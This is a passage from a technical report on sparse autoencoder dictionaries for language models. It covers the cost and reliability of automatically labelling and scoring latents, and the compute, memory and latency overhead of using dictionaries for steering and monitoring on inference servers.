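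Processing a billion tokens would take about 12 GPU-hours and produce 640 GB of records. The program could divide the records into files by latent number and sort each file separately. Or it could keep only a short list for each latent, with its strongest examples so far and a random sample of the others. With 100 examples per latent, the lists take about 1 GB, however long the corpus is.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels scored better on average when they sampled from all of a latent's examples instead of using only the strongest. For one latent, the strongest examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things. The broader sample produced a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the latent's activity better. For another latent, the strongest examples pointed clearly to food and leftovers, while the broader sample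 produced a vague label about prepositions and articles.

### Writing a million labels

Forty snippets contain 1,280 tokens, and the instructions and worked examples bring the total to roughly 2,000 per latent. Labeling every latent in the Llama dictionary once therefore takes about 2.1 billion tokens.

In July 2024, EleutherAI published prices for a shorter prompt of about 1,000 tokens. A million labels cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models. At 2,000 tokens per latent, the same prices per token bring the totals to about $320 and $6,700. For any other model, the total is about $2,100 for every dollar charged per million tokens.

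Labelling takes a lot of computation, even though prices are low. A model with 70 billion weights uses about 140 billion FLOPs per token, so processing 2.1 billion tokens takes 2.9 × 10^20 FLOPs. That is about four times the computation needed to train the Llama dictionary with sparse kernels.

Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both were similar to labels written by a person. A stronger labeling model may help more in harder tests. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a model write new texts from each label and checked whether those texts activated the latent. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, labels from GPT-4o mini scored 34% and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%.

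### Three ways to test a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most expensive test, simulation. The scorer reads a label and a text and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Most labels scored poorly, and just over 1,000 reached 0.8.

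Paulo and colleagues replaced these numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads five texts at a time and classifies each by whether it activates the latent. This tests whether the label identifies the right kind of text. Fuzzing tests whether the label also identifies the right tokens, by marking some words in each text and having the scorer judge whether the latent activates on them.

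The table shows the resources needed to score each label on 100 texts. The token counts are per latent, and the 2024 prices are for a million latents. The number of calls assumes one text per call for simulation.

| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | 100 | 496,900 | 46,700 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |
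| Simulation, all at once | 100 | 104,900 | 5 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Fuzzing | 20 | 19,600 | 249 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Detection | 20 | 17,000 | 240 | $5,900 | $55,000 |

The all-at-once version of simulation gets every prediction from a single pass over the text. It needs the scorer's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the strongest closed models do not supply, so a team using one of those models has to use the token-by-token version. For one dictionary of a million latents, that version would take about 11% of the computation used to pretrain Llama-3.1-8B, twice as much as dense training of all 96 dictionaries in a full suite. Much of each prompt is repeated, and a server that reuses its work on that part could cut this to about 2%.

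Even detection takes about eight times as many tokens as writing the label. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar ratio in actual spending, with about $5 to label 540 latents and $45 to score them with both detection and fuzzing. At that rate, labeling and scoring a million latents would cost about $93,000.

Some lower cost estimates include much less testing. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Based on EleutherAI's unit prices, the $1,300 appears to cover only five test texts per latent, which is too few to judge an individual label.

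### Pattern matching with N2G

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure both recall, the share of a latent's activity that a label predicts, and precision, the share of the label's predictions that are correct. Gao and colleagues considered simulation with GPT-4 far too expensive for measuring precision, so they used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a latent by short token patterns:

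1. Take up to 16 texts on which the latent is active.
2. Shorten each text from the front to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the latent stays active, that position can hold any token.
4. Add padding at the front to check whether the latent depends on its position in the text.

N2G needs no explainer or scorer. If a typical pattern has five tokens, these tests take about 740 tokens per latent, and the language model has to run only as far as the dictionary's layer. For the Llama dictionary, the tests take about four GPU-hours of arithmetic, while writing the labels with a 70-billion-parameter model takes nearly 50 times as much. Checking precision also takes little compute, because a program can search any amount of text for a pattern without using a language model to interpret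 it.

N2G describes latents as patterns of tokens, so it works only for simple ones. It can capture "don't stop" but not sarcasm or a legal argument. When Gao and colleagues replaced the latents' real values in GPT-2 with values predicted by N2G, the best result beat a model that predicts each word from the one before it, but most of what the dictionary reconstructed remained unexplained.

EleutherAI found that a substantial share of latents in GPT-2's early layers respond to particular tokens whatever the context. A program can identify these latents by placing their tokens among random words and checking whether the latents still activate. It can then label each one with a list of its tokens, so that only the remaining latents need a language model.

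### Do the cheap scores agree with simulation?

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores that different methods gave to 800 labels for Gemma 2 9B. Fuzzing ranked the labels much as simulation did, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order. The correlation with simulation was only 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding, which compares the label with each text by numerical similarity and costs about $500 per million latents.

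A score that agrees poorly with simulation is not necessarily worse, because simulation is imperfect too. On a smaller set of 81 labels, fuzzing correlated with human ratings at 0.69, slightly higher than simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The methods also disagree for identifiable reasons. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to guess which part of each address activated the latent. A vague label about linking verbs scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it described the right words but not the sentences in which they activated the latent.

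Fuzzing and detection together are therefore a reasonable replacement for simulation. But they seldom test a label on text where it is likely to be wrong, which is also one of simulation's main weaknesses.

### Why broad labels pass

Bills and colleagues found a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues point out that a label covering every use of "stop" scores well in simulation, even though it wrongly predicts activity on bus stops and stop signs. Overly broad labels are a bigger problem in wider dictionaries because their latents are more specific.

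Random test texts rarely reveal such errors. The average latent in the Llama dictionary is active on one token in 16,384, or about one 32-token snippet in 512. Suppose its label covers all of those snippets and an equal number on which the latent is inactive, so that half of its predictions are false. A random sample of 100 inactive snippets would contain none of the false matches with probability

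(1 − 1/511)^100 ≈ 82%

Most of the time, then, a label with a precision of 50% would get a perfect score.

Adding more random texts doesn't solve the problem, because the scorer makes mistakes too. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' judgements with those of GPT-4o. On texts that GPT-4o judged not to express a concept, GPT-4o mini agreed 93% of the time and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters 77%. Error rates of 7% or more would hide the label's own false matches, which occur on only 0.2% of texts.

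Choosing harder texts works better. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes tests with up to 50 texts on which the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction is active. A label about "stop" would probably fail on many of these texts. Finding similar latents is easy even among a million, since comparing every pair of decoder directions in the Llama dictionary takes less than half a minute of arithmetic on one GPU. Adding 50 texts to a test of 100 raises its cost by about half.

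Another option is to ask a model for ten texts that fit the label and run them through the dictionary. This takes perhaps 500 tokens per latent, compared with 17,000 for detection. If the label is too broad, many of the texts should fail to activate the latent. EleutherAI tried this on 300 GPT-2 labels, and a significant fraction produced no activating text, although this may have been partly due to the model that wrote the texts. The method can also miss errors when the model happens to produce typical contexts, such as "don't stop".

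Tests with real labels suggest that false positives are common. *FADE* measures purity, which is high when the texts that activate a unit most strongly all express the concept in its label. Puri and colleagues used *FADE* on neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found that many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth of labels by simulation score had lower purity than average. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues found high error rates even among the labels GPT-4 was most confident in.

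A poor score may also come from the latent instead of the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a test that uses no label. A language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a latent, and the score is the share of these texts that activate it too. If a latent often stays inactive on texts that people cannot tell apart from its original examples, rewording the label will not make it reliable. The test detects missed activations but not false positives.

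### Explainers that read the latent directly

A specialised explainer can label a latent without seeing any examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to do this for latents from Llama Scope. The latent's direction replaces a word in the prompt, and the model learns to write the latent's label from Neuronpedia, a public collection of dictionaries and labels.

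A judge model rated the explainer's labels for unseen latents 76 out of 100 for similarity to Neuronpedia's. Copying the label of the most similar known latent scored 59. Training the explainer on 0.8% of the latents gave 71% of the final judge score and 80% of the final simulation score. For the Llama dictionary, a team could therefore label about 8,400 latents in the usual way and use the explainer for the rest. At roughly 100 tokens per label, the remaining million would take about an hour of arithmetic on one GPU.

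The saving lowers accuracy, since 71% of the final score is about 54, slightly less than copying scores with all the labels. The explainer also picks up Neuronpedia's mistakes, including labels that are too broad. Its labels come without examples, so the team still has to run a corpus through the dictionary to check them.

He, Zhao and colleagues try to correct some of these mistakes with feedback from the language model. Their explainer proposes several labels for a latent, another model writes texts from each label, and training favours the label whose texts activate the latent most strongly. On Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the texts written from the trained explainer's labels activated the right latent at one layer and 52% at another, slightly more than with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the training reward depends only on the most successful text, so a label can get full reward even if its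 other texts leave the latent inactive. The reward therefore does little to discourage false positives.

### Labels from a latent's effect on the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents VocabProj, a method that labels a latent by its effect on what the model writes, without searching for activating text. VocabProj multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. An explainer then writes a label from the 50 tokens that the latent promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most. The multiplication takes a few seconds for all million latents in the Llama dictionary, and the token lists are much shorter than 40 snippets.

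A second method, TokenChange, amplifies each latent while the model reads 32 short prompts, and records which tokens become more likely. This takes up to about 12 GPU-hours for a million latents, but it measures each latent's effect on the model's predictions.

Labels from both methods usually predicted a latent's effect on the model better than labels from activating text did, but predicted what activates it less well. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. One latent was active on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Labels based only on input can miss a latent's effect on output. Shone and Dunlap found this with their neuron that adds the name John, whose existing label described when it was active but did not mention the name.

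VocabProj works poorly in early layers, where a latent's effect on the output is less direct, and neither method suits latents that track position or anything else that is hard to put into words. Output-based labels also don't describe which texts activate a latent, so researchers who use them to search a corpus should expect false positives.

### Scoring a sample and labelling on demand

A team that only wants to compare dictionaries can score a small random sample of latents from each. Ghilardi and colleagues used 64 per dictionary. The spread of detection scores that Paulo and colleagues report suggests that the average of 64 should be accurate to within about 0.04, and the average of 1,000 to within about 0.01. Scoring 1,000 latents by detection takes 17 million tokens instead of 18 billion. The sample can be used to estimate the quality of a typical label, but not to find which of the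 other labels are wrong.

To label on demand, a team keeps the 1 GB of example positions and writes a label only when a latent turns up in an experiment. Because it writes far fewer labels, it can afford an agent that tests its own labels. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a hypothesis, tests it on texts that should and should not activate the latent, including adversarial ones, and revises it for up to three rounds. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that a more elaborate agent, which also steers the model, costs $0.39 to $1.70 per latent. At those rates, labelling a thousand latents would cost $390 to $1,700, and labelling the whole dictionary would cost $0.4 million to $1.8 million.

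Nobody can search unlabelled latents by name. A researcher looking for latents about deception would have to collect deceptive texts and see which latents they activate, and would miss any that respond only to kinds of deception absent from those texts. Writing a rough label for every latent in a single dictionary with a small model costs hundreds of dollars, so it makes sense to do that and to test a label carefully only before relying on it. For all 96 dictionaries, with 101 million latents, the rough labels would cost about $32,000 at the 2024 price of GPT-4o mini, and scoring them by detection with Llama 70B would add about $590,000.

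## What does a dictionary add to the cost of running a served model?

Once a team has labelled a dictionary, it can use the latents while the language model answers users, for example to flag personal data in a message or to change the model's behaviour. Training happens once, but using the latents adds computation for every token. The added computation can range from almost none to more than the language model itself uses, depending on how much of the dictionary has to run for each token.

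### Four uses

Llama-3.1-8B takes about 15 GFLOPs per token, not counting the input embedding table, which is used only for lookups. Its weights take up 16 GB in 16-bit format. The table shows what the Llama dictionary adds.

| Use | Dictionary weights in memory | FLOPs per token | Share of the model's FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one fixed decoder direction | 8 KB | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Watch 100 chosen latents | 0.8 MB | 0.8 million | 0.005% |
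| Compute all latents | 8.6 GB | 8.6 billion | 57% |
| Replace the activation with its reconstruction | 17 GB | 8.6 billion (17 billion with a dense decoder) | 57% (115%) |

To steer the model with a latent, an engineer multiplies the latent's decoder direction by a chosen strength in advance, and the server adds the result to each activation. This takes d additions per activation, where d is the activation's dimension, and doesn't use the encoder. Monitoring a latent takes one dot product between the activation and the latent's encoder direction, or 2 × d FLOPs.

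Computing every latent takes a full encoder pass. A team needs this when it doesn't know in advance which latents will matter, for example when it logs all active latents for later investigation. Replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction also requires the decoder matrix, but the decoder's arithmetic is negligible with a sparse kernel.

The encoder adds a smaller percentage of compute when the model is larger or the dictionary is narrower. On Llama-3.1-70B, where d is 8,192, an encoder with 1,048,576 latents takes 17 GFLOPs per token, about 12% of the model's 140 GFLOPs. On the 8B model, an encoder with 131,072 latents adds about 7%.

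### Why clamping needs the current value

Clamping a latent means holding it at a chosen value c whatever the text contains. The server has to add the difference between c and the latent's current value:

x′ = x + (c − z_i) × w_i

Here z_i is the current value of latent i, w_i is its decoder direction, and c is the target value. Suppose c is 10. On a token where the latent is at 2, the server adds 8 times the direction, and on a token where it is inactive, the server adds 10 times the direction. Adding 8 times the direction on every token would instead bring the latent to 10 in the first case and 8 in the second. Adding a constant may be good enough for strengthening a concept, but subtracting one works badly for switching a concept off, because it also pushes activations away from the concept on tokens where it was absent.

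Clamping one latent takes about 4 × d FLOPs, half to read its value and half to add the correction. Under TopK, reading the value requires scoring every latent. But Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* notes that BatchTopK dictionaries typically switch to a JumpReLU threshold after training. With that threshold, a server can check a few latents without scoring the rest.

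### Prefill and decode

In prefill, when the model processes the prompt, the GPU loads each weight once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. At 400 trillion FLOPs per second, a prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about 75 milliseconds, and scoring every latent adds 43 milliseconds.

In decode, each step produces only one token per request, but the GPU still has to load all the weights. For a single user, an H100 needs about 4.5 milliseconds to load 15 GB of weights and only 0.04 milliseconds for the arithmetic. The encoder adds 8.6 GB of weights, which take another 2.6 milliseconds to load. The increase is again 57%, but the extra time per token is about 120 times what it is in prefill.

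Batching spreads the encoder's loading time over many users, because the server loads it once per step for all requests. The server must also load each request's KV cache, which stores the model's results for earlier tokens and takes about 131 KB per token on Llama-3.1-8B. With 64 requests of 4,000 tokens each, the caches take 34 GB, so a step takes about 14.5 milliseconds without the dictionary. The encoder still adds 2.6 milliseconds, but this now adds only 18% to the step time. Beyond roughly 120 tokens per step, the encoder's arithmetic takes longer than loading it, and the time it adds grows with the batch, as it does in prefill.

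A routed encoder would reduce the arithmetic, but a large decode batch would still load most of its experts.

The dictionary also takes memory that the KV caches could use. An 80 GB GPU has about 64 GB left after loading Llama-3.1-8B, and the dictionary's two matrices together would take 27% of that. The server could then handle fewer requests at once, which lowers throughput even if the dictionary's computation is fast. A team that only reads latents can leave out the decoder and halve the dictionary's memory use.

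### Batches with different settings for each user

Inference servers merge requests into batches that change at every step. In the same batch, one user may want a latent turned up, another may want it turned down, and most may want no intervention. A simple program that modifies a layer's whole output would steer every request in the batch.

*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute for the open-source server vLLM, reads the server's records to find where each request's tokens begin and end. It then applies a steering vector only to the tokens of the request it was meant for. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) uses a table with one bit for each pair of request and intervention, which the GPU checks as it processes each token.

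With either method, a request that needs every latent delays other users' requests in the same decode step, because the GPU has to load the whole encoder. A provider could avoid this by sending such requests to separate servers.

Steering also complicates the reuse of cached prompts. Servers often save the KV cache for a common opening, such as a company's standard instructions, and reuse it for later requests. If the server steered the model while it read that opening, the saved cache includes the steering's effect and is wrong for an unsteered request. The system by Blum and colleagues does not yet support different interventions on requests that share a saved opening.

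### Models split across GPUs

GPUs that share a model all hold the same complete residual stream after they combine their results for a layer. *vLLM-Lens* therefore copies activations from only one GPU. It applies steering on all of them, because adding the steering direction on only one would leave the others with a different activation.

An 8 KB direction is small enough to copy to every GPU. A full dictionary must either be copied to every GPU, which leaves less memory for all the KV caches, or be split across the GPUs, which then have to exchange candidate scores at every step.

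### Recorded operations

A language model runs hundreds of short GPU operations for each generated token, and starting them one by one from the CPU takes time. CUDA graphs save that time by replaying a recorded sequence with one command. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a replay must use the same operations, memory addresses and batch size as the recording, so servers record graphs for a set of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. A step with 31 tokens can use a graph for 32. Prompt lengths vary too much for this to work well in prefill. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), vLLM and SGLang can record decode as a whole but record prefill only in pieces.

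Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a Python function that runs when a layer finishes. Ordinary hooks don't run during a replay, so the server has to start every operation separately instead of using the recording. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that a recording cut each step by 3.05 milliseconds, or about 21%, for one user of Qwen-2.5-7B on an H100. Giving up the recording would therefore add slightly more time than scoring a million latents of the Llama dictionary.

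The solution is to record the intervention as part of the graph. The server reserves a fixed place in memory for the steering vector and its strength, and changes these values between steps without recording a new graph. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does this by default and lets each request override the steering settings. Blum and colleagues can also disable an intervention's operations inside an existing graph within microseconds. Restarting vLLM to record a new graph takes 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and users get no answers during that time.

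Goodfire's steering of Kimi K2 Thinking had to work during decode, because the company turned latents up and down while the model was writing its chain of thought, the reasoning that precedes its answer. Goodfire built the steering on the modified SGLang server it had used to harvest activations. The harvest had avoided both decode and CUDA graphs. Goodfire's post doesn't explain how the steering works or give a figure for the slowdown.

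### Measured slowdowns

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in vLLM with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents NNsight, a more flexible research tool, and a service that lets many researchers run their own interventions on one shared copy of a model. Blum and colleagues compared their system with NNsight and TransformerLens, another research library. The baseline for every row in the table is vLLM without interventions.

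| Intervention | Language model | Effect | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer one layer, inside the CUDA graph | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% more time between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| Steer one layer with NNsight | Llama-3.1-8B | 154% more | Blum and colleagues |
| Steer one layer with TransformerLens | Llama-3.1-8B | 443% more | Blum and colleagues |
| Steer one layer, long answers | 1.5B Qwen model | 4.2% lower throughput | Xu and colleagues |
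| Steer all 28 layers, long answers | 1.5B Qwen model | 6.5% lower throughput | Xu and colleagues |
| Copy out one layer's activations | OPT-30B | about 20% slower | *vLLM-Lens* |
| Run a dictionary at one layer | four models | 2.6% to 9.1% more time between tokens | Blum and colleagues |
| Run dictionaries at five layers | four models | 13.5% to 42.8% more | Blum and colleagues |

Adding a vector takes so little arithmetic that software overhead must account for nearly all of the steering slowdowns. In tests by Xu and colleagues, steering one layer reduced throughput by about two-thirds as much as steering all 28 layers. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports the same pattern in a robot-control model. Three steering methods with different amounts of arithmetic each added about 31 milliseconds to a 127-millisecond call, and the hook accounted for almost all of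 the added time.

Other tests found no slowdown from steering, but they used slower baselines. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three methods on Llama-3.3-70B, and all stayed within about 1% of the unsteered model, which took 60.88 milliseconds per token for one user. Four H100s working in parallel could load that model's weights in about 11 milliseconds, so a small extra operation would be hard to notice against this baseline. The large percentages for research tools may also be going out of date. In a provisional test by the *vLLM-Lens* developers, a newer version of NNsight matched their plug-in on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four.

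The memory that full dictionaries take up can slow a server more than their computation does. Blum and colleagues ran five full dictionaries on Llama-3.1-70B, using four A100s and long requests that strained the KV cache. The dictionaries took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Switching off their computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their memory to the cache raised it by another 20%. The server could then handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

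If each GPU held complete 16-bit copies of the dictionaries, 11.5 GB would correspond to about 70,000 latents per dictionary. The Llama dictionary has 15 times as many, so it would probably cause a much larger slowdown than the single-layer ones in the table.

### Monitoring outside the main model

A monitor that only reads activations can run on different hardware from the served model. Goodfire and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, did this in 2025 to find personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads each message alongside the main model. A dictionary with 32,768 latents, used without its decoder, encodes the copy's activations at layer 12, and a small classifier labels each token as a name, address, phone number, email address or none of these.

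Running the language model to layer 12 takes about 5.5 GFLOPs per token, and the encoder adds 5%. With 1,048,576 latents, the encoder would take more computation than running the language model to that layer.

Goodfire reports that the system cost 10 times less than asking GPT-5 Mini to find the personal information and 500 times less than asking Claude Opus 4.1, at comparable accuracy. The saving comes from using a small model, so a classifier that reads raw activations would save as much. Classifiers that read the dictionary's latents were more accurate than those on real messages, after training only on synthetic ones. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better, depending on the measure. However, the company can add classifiers for other kinds of content at almost no extra running cost, because they all use the same latents.

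A provider could also send activations from the main model to a separate GPU that holds the dictionary. At 7,435 tokens per second, the speed Blum and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on two A100s, one layer's activations amount to only 61 MB per second. One H100 at 400 trillion FLOPs per second could score all 1,048,576 latents for about six such servers. This setup would take almost no memory from the KV cache, but copying the activations would slow the server, as the 20% slowdown with *vLLM-Lens* shows. The results would also arrive too late to change the token that produced them.

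### Lost quality and the reconstruction error

Replacing activations with reconstructions makes the language model's predictions worse, which can cost the provider far more than the extra computation. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents at one layer of GPT-4, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If model size and the amount of training text grow in equal proportion, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third as many weights. The provider would be paying to run GPT-4 and a dictionary for predictions that a model about a third of GPT-4's size could match.

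The same dictionary preserves 98.2% of the model's performance by a more common measure, which compares the loss with the dictionary to the loss when the activation is set to zero. Even poor reconstructions score well on this measure because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18, and developers use a great deal of compute to reduce loss by 0.18.

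Replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions harms performance more at some layers than at others. On Qwen3-1.7B, He et al. found that reconstructions of the residual stream preserved performance well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and gradually better after that. Raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 generally reduced the harm, although it barely changed explained variance.

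A server can avoid this loss by keeping the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. It computes the error e = x − x̂, changes the chosen latents, decodes all the latents and adds e back. If no latent changes, the result equals the original activation, so the model's predictions stay the same.

For example, suppose an activation is (2, 4) and two active latents reconstruct it as (1, 5), so the error is (1, −1). One of the latents has the value 1 and the decoder direction (1, 3). Raising it to 3 changes the reconstruction to (3, 11), and adding the error gives (4, 10). The clamping formula gives the same answer directly:

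(2, 4) + (3 − 1) × (1, 3) = (4, 10)

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so the server never has to compute it. Keeping the error therefore preserves quality and means the server only has to read and change the chosen latents.

The disadvantage of keeping the error is that it can contain concepts the dictionary failed to represent. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in the error. If part of a dangerous concept is in that remainder, switching off the concept's latent will not remove it completely. A team that wants the model to use only information from known latents has to discard the error and accept the lower quality.
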